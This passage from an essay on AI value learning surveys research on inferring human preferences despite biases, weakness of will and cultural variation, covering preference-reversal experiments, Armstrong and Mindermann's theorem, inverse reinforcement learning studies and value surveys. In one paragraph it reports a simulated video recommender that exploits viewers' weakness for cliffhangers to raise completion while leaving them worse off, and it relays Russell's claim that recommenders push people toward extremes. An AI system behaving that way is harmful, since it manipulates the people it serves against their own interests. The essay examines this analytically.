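Or the cook may wrongly believe that the handle stays cool. A false belief biases behaviour in the same direction every time, so a learner that treats it as noise becomes surer of the wrong answer the longer it watches. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long their work will take. A learner that knows only about random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even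 later.

People can also know what they want and fail to do it, which philosophers call weakness of will. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) mention a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. They model such cases with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But a month ahead, the same person plans to wait for the larger amount, because $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44. With a constant discount factor, the person would make the same choice at both times.

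Finally, the preference itself may not be settled. It may have changed, or the person may never have had one. Russell told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that he has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, and doesn't know which group he belongs to.

A camera in the kitchen would record the same bare hand in each of these cases, but they call for different kinds of help. A machine should hand the glove to a cook who forgot it, and warn a cook who wrongly thinks the handle is cool. If the cook's resolve tends to fail, the machine might leave the glove beside the stove beforehand. It is much less clear what the machine should do for a cook who has no settled view about burns.

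### Reversed gambles and cold water

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

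When 173 students chose between pairs of bets, they picked the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them then set a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. For those pairs, a machine would infer that these students preferred the safer bet if it learned from their choices, but the riskier bet if it learned from their prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran two more versions. The table gives the share of choices that the same person's prices later contradicted.

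| Experiment | Chose safer bet, priced riskier one higher | Chose riskier bet, priced safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real winnings | 56% | 11% |

Random slips should produce reversals in both directions, and Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the rarer kind to carelessness or a change of strategy, but the common kind needs another explanation. Students who reversed had rated their original preferences as being just as strong as other students did. In the third experiment, each student saw every pair three times and heard their earlier answers before making a final decision, yet the reversals persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas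 casino.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. They have no such starting point when choosing between two bets. In the second experiment, which used 49 pairs, a relatively larger prize made people more likely to price the riskier bet higher but had practically no effect on which bet they chose. The size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. The inconsistency is therefore systematic, but the data don't show whether the price or the choice was the mistake, and Lichtenstein and Slovic remark that "one need not call this behavior irrational".

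Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, were more willing to use the word "mistake". In one trial, 32 students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 students chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 people in a second run of the experiment.

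Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to people remembering pain mainly by its worst and last moments, with little regard for how long it lasted. The results fit this account well. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell at the end of the longer trial, 17 chose to repeat it, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

A machine that saw only the choices could also conclude that the students accepted extra pain to get a more pleasant memory. Kahneman and colleagues reject this reading because no student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. They also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water. Both reasons seem sound, but they depend on people's ability to make sense of other people, and the experiment did not test the towel offer. Asking the students would have misled the machine further, because on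 average they said that the longer trial had caused less discomfort overall.

Both experiments use choices designed to expose inconsistency, so everyday choices may be more consistent. In 2014 Choi and colleagues scored members of Dutch households on how close their choices under a budget came to passing a consistency test of the kind Afriat devised. Such scores measure how consistent a person's choices are, but not whether those choices served the person well. Someone who always underestimates the same risk could score highly, as could someone who always chooses what they like least.

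### One behaviour, many explanations

The person who always chooses what they like least is central to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of two hidden things. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. Mathematically, a planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy, π. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person's behaviour if

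p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner has the person's entire policy and a perfect model of the environment. It can therefore predict everything the person will do, and further observation would add nothing.

Even this learner cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces the person's policy π, so R is compatible with the behaviour. This one-line proof holds for anything a person might do or say.

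Suppose a cook always uses a glove for hot pans and a bare hand for cold ones. At least four explanations fit perfectly.

| What the cook wants | How the cook turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To avoid burns, and to avoid the small bother of a glove | Chooses the best option |
| To get burned, and to enjoy the small pleasure of a glove | Always chooses the worst option |
| Nothing at all | Follows a fixed routine |
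| To use a glove on hot pans and a bare hand on cold ones, for its own sake | Chooses whatever is most rewarding at that moment |

A machine that accepted the first explanation would pass the cook the glove. Under the second, hiding the glove would help the cook, and under the third, nothing the machine did would matter. The fourth goes wrong when the cook forgets the glove and gets burned. A learner that explains all behaviour this way would conclude that the cook wanted to use a bare hand that time, because the explanation doesn't allow for mistakes.

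The second explanation is an instance of a general method. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner, −p, which responds to a reward function R as p would respond to −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Every sensible account of a person therefore has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and is very bad at getting it.

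Amin and Singh's experimenter could tell some rival explanations apart by changing the environment, but no such change will distinguish a cook from the cook's mirror image, because the two behave identically in every environment. A machine can't protect itself by choosing a cautious compromise either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

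### Why simpler explanations do not win

The mirror-image cook seems absurd. When an absurd explanation fits the data, scientists usually prefer a simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test this principle using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the person's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The strange explanations are only slightly more complex than the policy. Describing a cook who wants nothing takes the cook's routine, a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward. Describing a cook who wants to do whatever they do takes the routine and an instruction to award a point for following it.

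A sensible explanation must specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper's preferences would have to say how far anchoring distorted each price. This detail makes the explanation longer, so a learner that favours short explanations will tend to reject it.

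Some steps of the argument are more secure than others. The results about the strange explanations hold only for a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that represents the sensible explanation by a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. The conjecture seems likely to me, as it would to anyone who has tried to list their own biases, but it is unproven. The problem with the mirror image doesn't depend on it, though. The mirror image differs from the sensible explanation by only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity could never favour the sensible explanation by more than a trivial amount.

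Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that it cannot get from any amount of observation. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from a description of what is. They do not consider the problem hopeless, since a few modest assumptions might be enough for a learner to work out the rest.

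### How people read one another

An obvious objection is that people guess what their friends want all the time, the friends often confirm the guesses, and the guesses help to predict what the friends will do next. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give an example of such an assumption: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and being angry is not pleasant for them. People rarely state this assumption because it seems too obvious.

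In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell gives a more combative answer. He says it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best move. Kasparov would also have to show the opposite of what he felt, celebrating victories that made him miserable. Russell recognises this as an old idea in philosophy, which he associates with Donald Davidson, but objects that it deprives the word "preference" of any meaning. If a player resigns every time he could win in one move, it makes no sense to say that he wants to win.

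Russell therefore proposes assuming "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the right choice when it is obvious. Someone who takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal wants the money. A learner can use such easy cases to interpret harder ones, such as the games of Go that Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo. Lee made losing moves because he couldn't calculate the winning ones, and a learner could infer this from how he played when the winning move was obvious.

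Minimal rationality is itself a normative assumption, so Russell has supplied what Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, and he describes the difference between them as perhaps one of emphasis. His assumption rules out the cook who wants to be burned and the cook who wants nothing. But it doesn't rule out the cook who wants to do whatever the cook does, because that cook makes the obvious choice every time. A learner would also have to assume, roughly, that people care about outcomes such as burns and that the same want applies across many situations. Few people would dispute that either, but Gorman and Armstrong think that writing out the full list of such assumptions by hand would be prohibitively complex.

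Calling a choice "obvious" also requires a judgement. A choice between 60 seconds of pain and the same 60 seconds followed by 30 more sounds as easy as the choice between money and coal, yet most of Kahneman's students chose the extra pain. The choice was harder than it sounds because they had to rely on memory, but a learner would need to know that already to exclude their choice from the easy cases.

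On Armstrong's account, people can interpret one another's behaviour because they have similar standards for deciding when somebody has made a mistake. This reply to the theorem therefore depends on a different kind of similarity from the shared-values hypothesis, which is that people want many of the same things. Two cooks who disagree about how much burns matter can still agree that a third cook, who yelped and dropped the pan, picked it up by mistake. And two people who dislike pain equally may disagree about whether the students in the cold-water experiment chose badly.

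These standards overlap a good deal, but not completely. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

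Armstrong accepts that people can usually estimate what others want, which he attributes to the similarity of human minds, but he doubts that these estimates hold in unfamiliar situations. Programmers building a clickbait detector, for instance, collect headlines that people will click on but that the programmers think people wouldn't really want to read about. This builds the programmers' own judgement of what counts as a mistake into the detector, though they may think of it as ordinary debugging. The detector will work for users who share that judgement and for headlines like those collected, but Armstrong expects it to generalise poorly beyond them. A very capable machine could create situations that nobody's intuitions fit, such as ones in which people have altered their own minds. His doubt therefore applies mainly to such machines, which are the ones that worry Russell most, and matters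 little for a kitchen robot.

### Building models of error

Researchers have tried to supply some of the missing assumptions by describing particular biases mathematically. Evans and colleagues built a learner that considers a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together, and tested it in a small simulated town. In one episode, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and reaches the café.

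The learner can use hyperbolic discounting to explain both routes. Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her when she gets close. Beth is *sophisticated*, so she foresees the temptation and plans around it. Both may prefer the café when they set out. A learner that modelled only random error would have to treat Alice's route as a clumsy way to get a doughnut.

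In another test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's longer route to the café. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Of 50 human judges who saw the same three trips, 54% agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting would have inferred a preference for doughnuts because the person ate them more often.

Both 59% and 54% are near an even split, which makes their closeness less impressive. In a separate test, people who knew nothing about Alice's or Beth's preferences wrote their own explanations of the routes, and they suggested false beliefs or an ordinary liking for a particular shop more often than temptation. Evans and colleagues also judge their learner by its agreement with people, so they assume the human standards that, according to the theorem, a learner must get from somewhere. They name finding another way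 to judge the learner as a priority.

A learner whose model leaves out a bias can badly misjudge what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rationality with some noise is very confident that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person finally does it, this learner treats the whole episode as noise and returns to roughly its initial beliefs. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

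Steinhardt and Evans point out that the model can be wrong about other things too. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to enjoy walking, and someone who keeps forgetting a password may seem to like resetting it. If a pilot who is attacked hits back by reflex, a learner has to decide whether to count the blow as an action that reveals what the pilot wants.

Russell thinks the biggest departure from rationality is that people choose within a hierarchy of commitments. A person giving an interview could stop to trade shares or protest about climate change, but carries on talking because they agreed to the interview, perhaps to promote a book. A learner with no information about the commitment would look for reasons why this person dislikes trading shares.

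Accurate predictions don't reliably expose these errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that believes the person enjoys boring work will be right 99% of the time, and may predict better than one that understands the goal but has some details slightly wrong. A method that rewards accurate prediction could therefore select the worse account of what the person wants.

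Shah and colleagues tried to have a learner discover people's biases from data instead of specifying them in advance. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the learner knows what the person wants in some of those tasks or that the person is close to rational. They tested both approaches on simulated people moving around a grid, some rational and others impatient, overconfident, short-sighted or prone to random errors. They scored each approach by the reward a machine could obtain for the person by acting on what it had learned, as a percentage of the maximum.

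| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is noisily rational | 80% |
| The person is close to rational, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| Known wants in some tasks, with biases to be learned | 90% |

Learning the biases therefore helped, but it required a neural network that could only approximate a person's planning. When the person was rational, an exact model of planning scored 98% and the network about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. That conclusion is fair only where the exact model is roughly right, because that model scored 9% when the person was noisily rational.

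The most telling result comes from a version that started without the assumption that people are close to rational. When the person was rational, this version scored 3%, compared with 88% for the version with the assumption. Yet it predicted that person's moves in new grids better, by 72% to 64%. As the theorem allows, it improved at prediction while learning almost nothing about what the person wanted.

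Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases can help a learner that models them correctly. In one of their simulations, a far-sighted driver merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the learner can't tell from the manoeuvre how much they care. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed leaves the road to overtake, while one who cares less merges. With four possible reward functions, watching the short-sighted driver gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the right one, while watching the far-sighted driver gave it almost none.

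Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments, and seven of them made the person's wants easier to infer at some level of severity. But when the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough. This is encouraging, but they told the learner which kind of bias to expect, which behaviour alone cannot reveal.

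A good model of people's mistakes could also be used to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day and tries to get people to watch it to the end. Whether people finished depended partly on what they enjoyed and on their weakness for tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that had information about both got people to finish 77% of its videos, but left them worse off on average than if they had done something else. A system that chose what people would enjoy most got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off. The simulation shows why a machine's ability to recognise mistakes doesn't protect people unless the machine also aims to help them avoid those mistakes. It can't show how common such conflicts between completion and wellbeing are, because Gorman and Armstrong built the conflict in by giving the tricks no value to the viewer.

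### Whether there are settled preferences to find

All these methods assume that people have real preferences, which their errors obscure. Some writers on AI safety doubt this. They regard "human values" as a convenient description of behaviour that can vary with the observer, just as a mountain with three summits can be counted as one mountain or three. Someone offered tea or coffee may have no preference until asked, and may then form one that depends on how the question is worded. If these writers are right, there may be no definite preferences for a learner to recover by correcting for error.

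Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers fit this view well, since setting a price and making a choice seem to have produced different preferences. Other evidence often cited for it is weaker. In a 1973 experiment by Darley and Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of those in a hurry stopped for him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. This shows that a learner needs to know about the hurry. But the students may have cared about both the stranger and the talk, in which case the hurry changed how much stopping would interfere with the talk.

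One reply is that values may be real in the same sense as the files on a computer, as a description that works at the right level. Someone who tracked every particle in the machine could predict its behaviour without mentioning files, and could group the particles in countless other ways, yet the computer would still have files. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but engineers designed the software that reads a computer's files, and the nearest human equivalent of that software is the set of shared standards whose limits worry Armstrong.

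Some preferences are also more settled than others. The two bets in each pair had nearly the same average payoff, and the cold-water trials differed by half a minute and about one degree. Small influences can easily change choices like these. But almost everyone objects to losing a hand or a child, however the question is asked. The claim that values don't exist is therefore a serious problem for a machine that tries to learn everything a person wants, and much less so for one that needs only the basics.

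Preferences that change over time raise a different difficulty, because the machine itself may change them. Few adults want what they wanted at the age of three, so a machine has to keep updating its model of a person's preferences. But Russell argues that recommendation algorithms also change what people want, by pushing them towards extremes, where their clicks are easier to predict. If an algorithm did this, its predictions about a person would become more accurate, and the person might sincerely report liking what it showed them.

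## How far people share values, and how sharing helps a learner

If a machine had to work out each person's preferences, errors and changes of mind from that person's behaviour alone, it would need to observe each person for a long time. The third premise of the shared-values hypothesis is that people are alike enough for evidence about many of them to inform a model of each. Whether this is true depends on what it means to share a value, and people who argue about the premise often define that differently.

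### Senses of "shared"

Two drivers share a *list* of values if both care about, say, saving time and burning less fuel. They share an *order* if both care more about saving time. They share *weights* if each would burn the same amount of extra fuel to save a minute.

Two people can rank their values in the same order and still choose differently, because they give those values different weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver choosing between a short, congested city route and a slightly slower motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2, where a score nearer zero is better. The driver in the paper counts efficiency double, which favours the motorway (−5.4 against −5.6). A second driver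 who counted efficiency triple would rank the two values in the same order but favour the city route (−7.4 against −7.5).

| Driver | City route | Motorway | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts efficiency double | −5.6 | −5.4 | Motorway |
| Counts efficiency triple | −7.4 | −7.5 | City route |

Both drivers care about the same two things and rank efficiency first, but they take different roads. A machine given only this shared ranking couldn't predict which road either driver would take.

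People can also agree on how much a value matters but disagree about what it requires. Fairness may mean a balance of give and take to one person and an equal division of the work to another. Herodotus describes Greeks who burned their dead fathers and Callatians, an Indian people, who ate theirs. Each group was horrified by the other's custom, though both presumably wanted to honour their fathers. A machine that had learned from the Greeks that people honour their dead parents would have been right about the Callatians, but it would have outraged them if it had also learned to burn the bodies.

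Sharing a value can even set people against each other. Kant repeats a joke that Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V were in perfect harmony because both wanted Milan. Knowing that they both wanted it would have helped a machine predict what each man would do, but it would not have helped the machine please them both.

The third premise strictly requires only that people's values follow a regular pattern, not that people agree in any of these senses. If half a town loves opera and the other half hates it, a machine given this information can infer which half a newcomer belongs to after one or two reactions, even though the average opinion, mild indifference, fits nobody.

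### How the average affects a guess about one person

Suppose a machine is estimating how much someone enjoys company, on a numerical scale. People's true values vary around the population average with variance T, where variance means the average squared distance from the average. Each observation gives the person's true value plus a random error with variance S. If both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives this estimate:

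estimate = w × observation + (1 − w) × population average, where w = T ÷ (T + S)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each person's estimate towards the average. With T = 1 and S = 4, w is 0.2, so the person's own behaviour gets a fifth of the weight. If the population average is 10 and someone's true value is 0, the machine's estimate will average 8. Averaging n observations reduces the error variance to S ÷ n, so the weight on the person's own behaviour approaches 1 as n grows.

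| Observations | Weight on the person's own behaviour | Average estimate (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 0.94 | 0.6 |

Pooling makes the estimates more accurate for most people. A machine that ignored the population and relied on one observation would have an average squared error of 4, and pooling cuts that to 0.8. The expected error falls for everyone whose true value lies within about 2.4 of the population average, which is nearly 99% of people. For the others, about one person in seventy, pooling increases the expected error. For the person at 0, the expected squared error rises from 4 to about 64.

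At 0, that person is ten standard deviations from the average, and a bell curve would practically never produce anyone so unusual. A machine that gets a reading of 0 therefore has good reason to doubt its assumptions about the population. Suppose it had assumed from the start a 1% chance that a person belongs to a much more varied group, with the same average but a variance of 100. A single reading of 0 would then bring its estimate down to about 0.6. But this helps only people who differ conspicuously from the average. After a reading of 7, the same machine would still estimate 9.4, because the reading would much more likely come from an ordinary person and noise.

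The formula handles core preferences awkwardly, because the more nearly universal a preference is, the smaller T becomes and the less a person's own behaviour counts. If T were 0.1, the machine would need 40 observations before it gave the person as much weight as the crowd, so a monk who did not want money might have to turn it down 40 times.

Pooling also cannot remove a bias that everybody has, such as underestimating how long work will take, because the population average will contain it too.

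### Learning from many people at once

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) call this problem multi-task IRL, whether the "tasks" are different jobs or different people doing the same job in their own way. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) treats each demonstrator's reward function as a draw from an unknown distribution. The learner infers the distribution and the individual reward functions together. In simulations, its advantage over simple imitation grew with the number of tasks. A rival method in the same simulations, which assumed that all demonstrators had one reward function, slowly got worse as more demonstrators were added.

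Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build shrinkage into the learning rule by penalising the squared distance between an agent's reward weights and the average across agents. They tested this in a 9-by-9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Three simulated agents placed the same value on dirt, grass and lava, but one liked only silver, another only gold, and the third liked both.

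The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations from each of two agents and a handful from a third. Two demonstrations from the third agent were enough for near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. Without the other agents' demonstrations, a learner needed at least 50, even in its best run. Gleave and Habryka also tried mixing all the demonstrations as if they came from a single agent. This worked for the agent who liked both metals, because that agent liked whatever either of the others liked. The mixed approach never earned a positive total reward for the agents who liked only one metal.

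The grid was a favourable case, because the agents disagreed about only two of the five materials. Even there, Gleave and Habryka got the best results from a pull of middle strength, and both a weaker and a stronger pull made the results erratic when there were few demonstrations. With no demonstrations from an agent who liked only one metal, every method failed.

Other people's behaviour is also useful because they have been in situations that the person whose values are being learned has not. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one agent's demonstrations tend to cover a small part of its world. Its method combines demonstrations across agents while keeping a separate reward function for each, and it recovers an agent's rewards better in places where that agent was never seen. When the learner doesn't know whose behaviour it is watching, it can sort the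 behaviour into clusters and infer a reward function for each, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also describes.

A learner can benefit from knowing how people differ as well as what they have in common. *Undertone* (2026) predicts how much a person will like an image, using ten of that person's ratings. Its model of taste has 391 weights, too many to determine from ten ratings, so it first uses 219 other raters to estimate the average taste and the usual ways people differ from it. The new person's ratings then mostly help choose among those known differences. If someone's taste were unusual in a way that none of the 219 shared, their ratings would barely change the estimate at first.

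A small amount of evidence about an individual may not correct a bad starting point, though more evidence should. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) tested this on researchers' judgements of scientific work. It varied the population model used as the starting point, while keeping each researcher's feedback and the adaptation method fixed. Scores ranged from 0.583 to 0.693, so the starting point still mattered after the system had adapted to each researcher.

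*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) adds two safeguards. Its population model reserves some probability for users unlike any earlier user, like the 1% in the example above. It also uses that model to choose which options to show a user only while the model predicts earlier users' choices better than a learner that treats each user separately. The second safeguard protects against a model that is bad for users in general, but it would not detect that a generally good model was wrong about the newest user.

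Evidence about minorities is mixed. In *Don't Waste It* (2025), a recommendation system served small groups of users worse than large ones until its designers gave each of nine groups its own component, which helped the small groups most. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted users into groups that supplied from 18 to 930 samples each. Its accuracy was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every sample did, so it was about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. Accuracy still ranged from 58% to 75% across individual groups, and a group's average can be high even if the system is consistently wrong about one member.

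### Shared rules

People who want quite different things may still follow the same rules, such as queueing or leaving a neighbour's apples alone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that assumes each agent pursues its own desires within a set of norms that nearly everyone obeys. If an agent passes up an obvious gain, that is evidence of a norm, and the learner can combine such evidence across the whole population.

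They tested it in a simulated orchard beside a river that agents must keep clean for the apples to grow. Three experienced agents followed five norms, which included staying away from apples on other agents' land and cleaning the river once it was more than 30% dirty. The newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. On average it found 83% of the norms they followed, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and punishment needed millions of steps.

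However, only 32% of the norms the newcomer accepted were real, typically about four out of 13. For example, it wrongly concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. The others kept the river cleaner than that, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions. It was also unsure of a real norm that required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which the newcomer took as evidence against the norm.

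Assuming that norms are shared therefore made the newcomer quick to learn norms but also too ready to believe in them. In another simulation by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, three agents started with no norms, but each assumed that the others had some. The agents converged on a common set of norms, many of which served no purpose. An observer who arrived later would have found real agreement that the agents' own assumption had produced.

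### Common meanings and personal weights

The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. The learner first acquires a *grounding*, which scores how well each action serves each value. It gets this from experts, who compare courses of action and judge how much better one serves a given value than the other. Everyone is supposed to share the grounding. The learner then watches an individual and infers that person's weights:

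reward for an action = w₁ × its score on value 1 + w₂ × its score on value 2 + …

They tested the method on simulated firefighters who had to balance professionalism against "proximity", the paper's term for saving lives at almost any cost. It recovered almost exactly the weights each agent gave these two values. For an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800.

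The method estimated weights less accurately in a simulation of drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights led to the same routes. The estimated weights still predicted 95% of the agent's preferences between random pairs of routes. As with the cooks and the greasy pan, the error would matter more in new conditions, such as if a new road were fast but made cars use a lot of fuel.

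An earlier paper by the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), used data on 388 real train travellers in Switzerland, each of whom chose nine times between two journeys. A single set of weights for time, cost and comfort matched 80.7% of a typical traveller's choices. Allowing three groups, each with its own weights, raised this to 84.5%.

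| Group | Travellers | Largest weight | How the group differed from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | Fewer business trips |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | More than twice as many business trips |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 | Nearly twice as many shopping trips, lower income |

The small gain from using three groups may not mean that the travellers nearly agreed on weights. The single set of weights counted only comfort, and the researchers had let the learner decide which journey was more comfortable in the 28% of cases where one journey had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. They suspect that it exploited this freedom, in which case "comfort" partly meant whatever most travellers chose. The groups also may not reflect lasting values, since a business traveller whose employer buys the ticket might care a great deal about cost on holiday.

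The method matched the meanings of all three values perfectly, but this doesn't show that the travellers agreed on them, because the researchers had written the definitions. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people nearly agree on what values mean, and give medicine as an example. The assumption seems reasonable for hospital staff trained in the same principles, but much less so for a whole country arguing about fairness. In their paper on individual agents, the group acknowledges that it can fail in multicultural societies.

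### An experiment with onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, asked whether IRL could detect a difference in altruism between two cultural groups. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. The participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a chef earns points by making onion soup. In the first 60-second round, the player's onions were close to the stove. A computer-controlled chef next door had to walk much further and signalled for help. The player could pass an onion across, but this took time and so lowered the player's score.

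Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for White players. The researchers then used IRL to infer a reward function for each group. Both functions gave a high value to onions in the player's own pot, but the Latino players' function gave a higher value to the other chef having an onion. Agents that used these reward functions reproduced the difference in the original kitchen and, without further training, in six new layouts.

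The agents also faced a different task, in which they could keep their savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent at each of 100 steps. To transfer the training to this task, the researchers translated "the other agent has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource" by hand. The agent trained on Latino players donated more often. No human played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in it. Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this, and they cite research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter framed it as a local custom of gift-giving.

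The groups overlapped heavily. In an earlier version of the study, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), Oliveira, Li and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.40. If the scores followed bell curves, which is only roughly true, a randomly chosen Latino player would have shared more than a randomly chosen White player about 61% of the time. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained 8% of the variation in sharing. A machine that guessed people's generosity from their ethnicity would often be wrong.

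Players' behaviour also changed quickly. In the second round they swapped sides, and half of them met a computer-controlled chef who gave them onions. In the third round, the players who had met this chef shared about twice as much as they had in the first. It is therefore unclear how much of the original difference reflects a lasting value and how much reflects what people expected of a stranger in a game where points earned no money.

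### Evidence from surveys and ethnography

Much of the evidence on how far values vary around the world comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and his collaborators, who ask people how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average rankings of ten broad values in samples from 13 nations, then in schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) consistently ranked highest, while power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated with the overall ranking at 0.8 or higher.

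This is good evidence that nations' average rankings follow a common order, but it leaves room for serious disagreement. A nation could swap its first and fifth values and still have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the other nations. Even nations with identical average rankings may contain people who hold every possible order.

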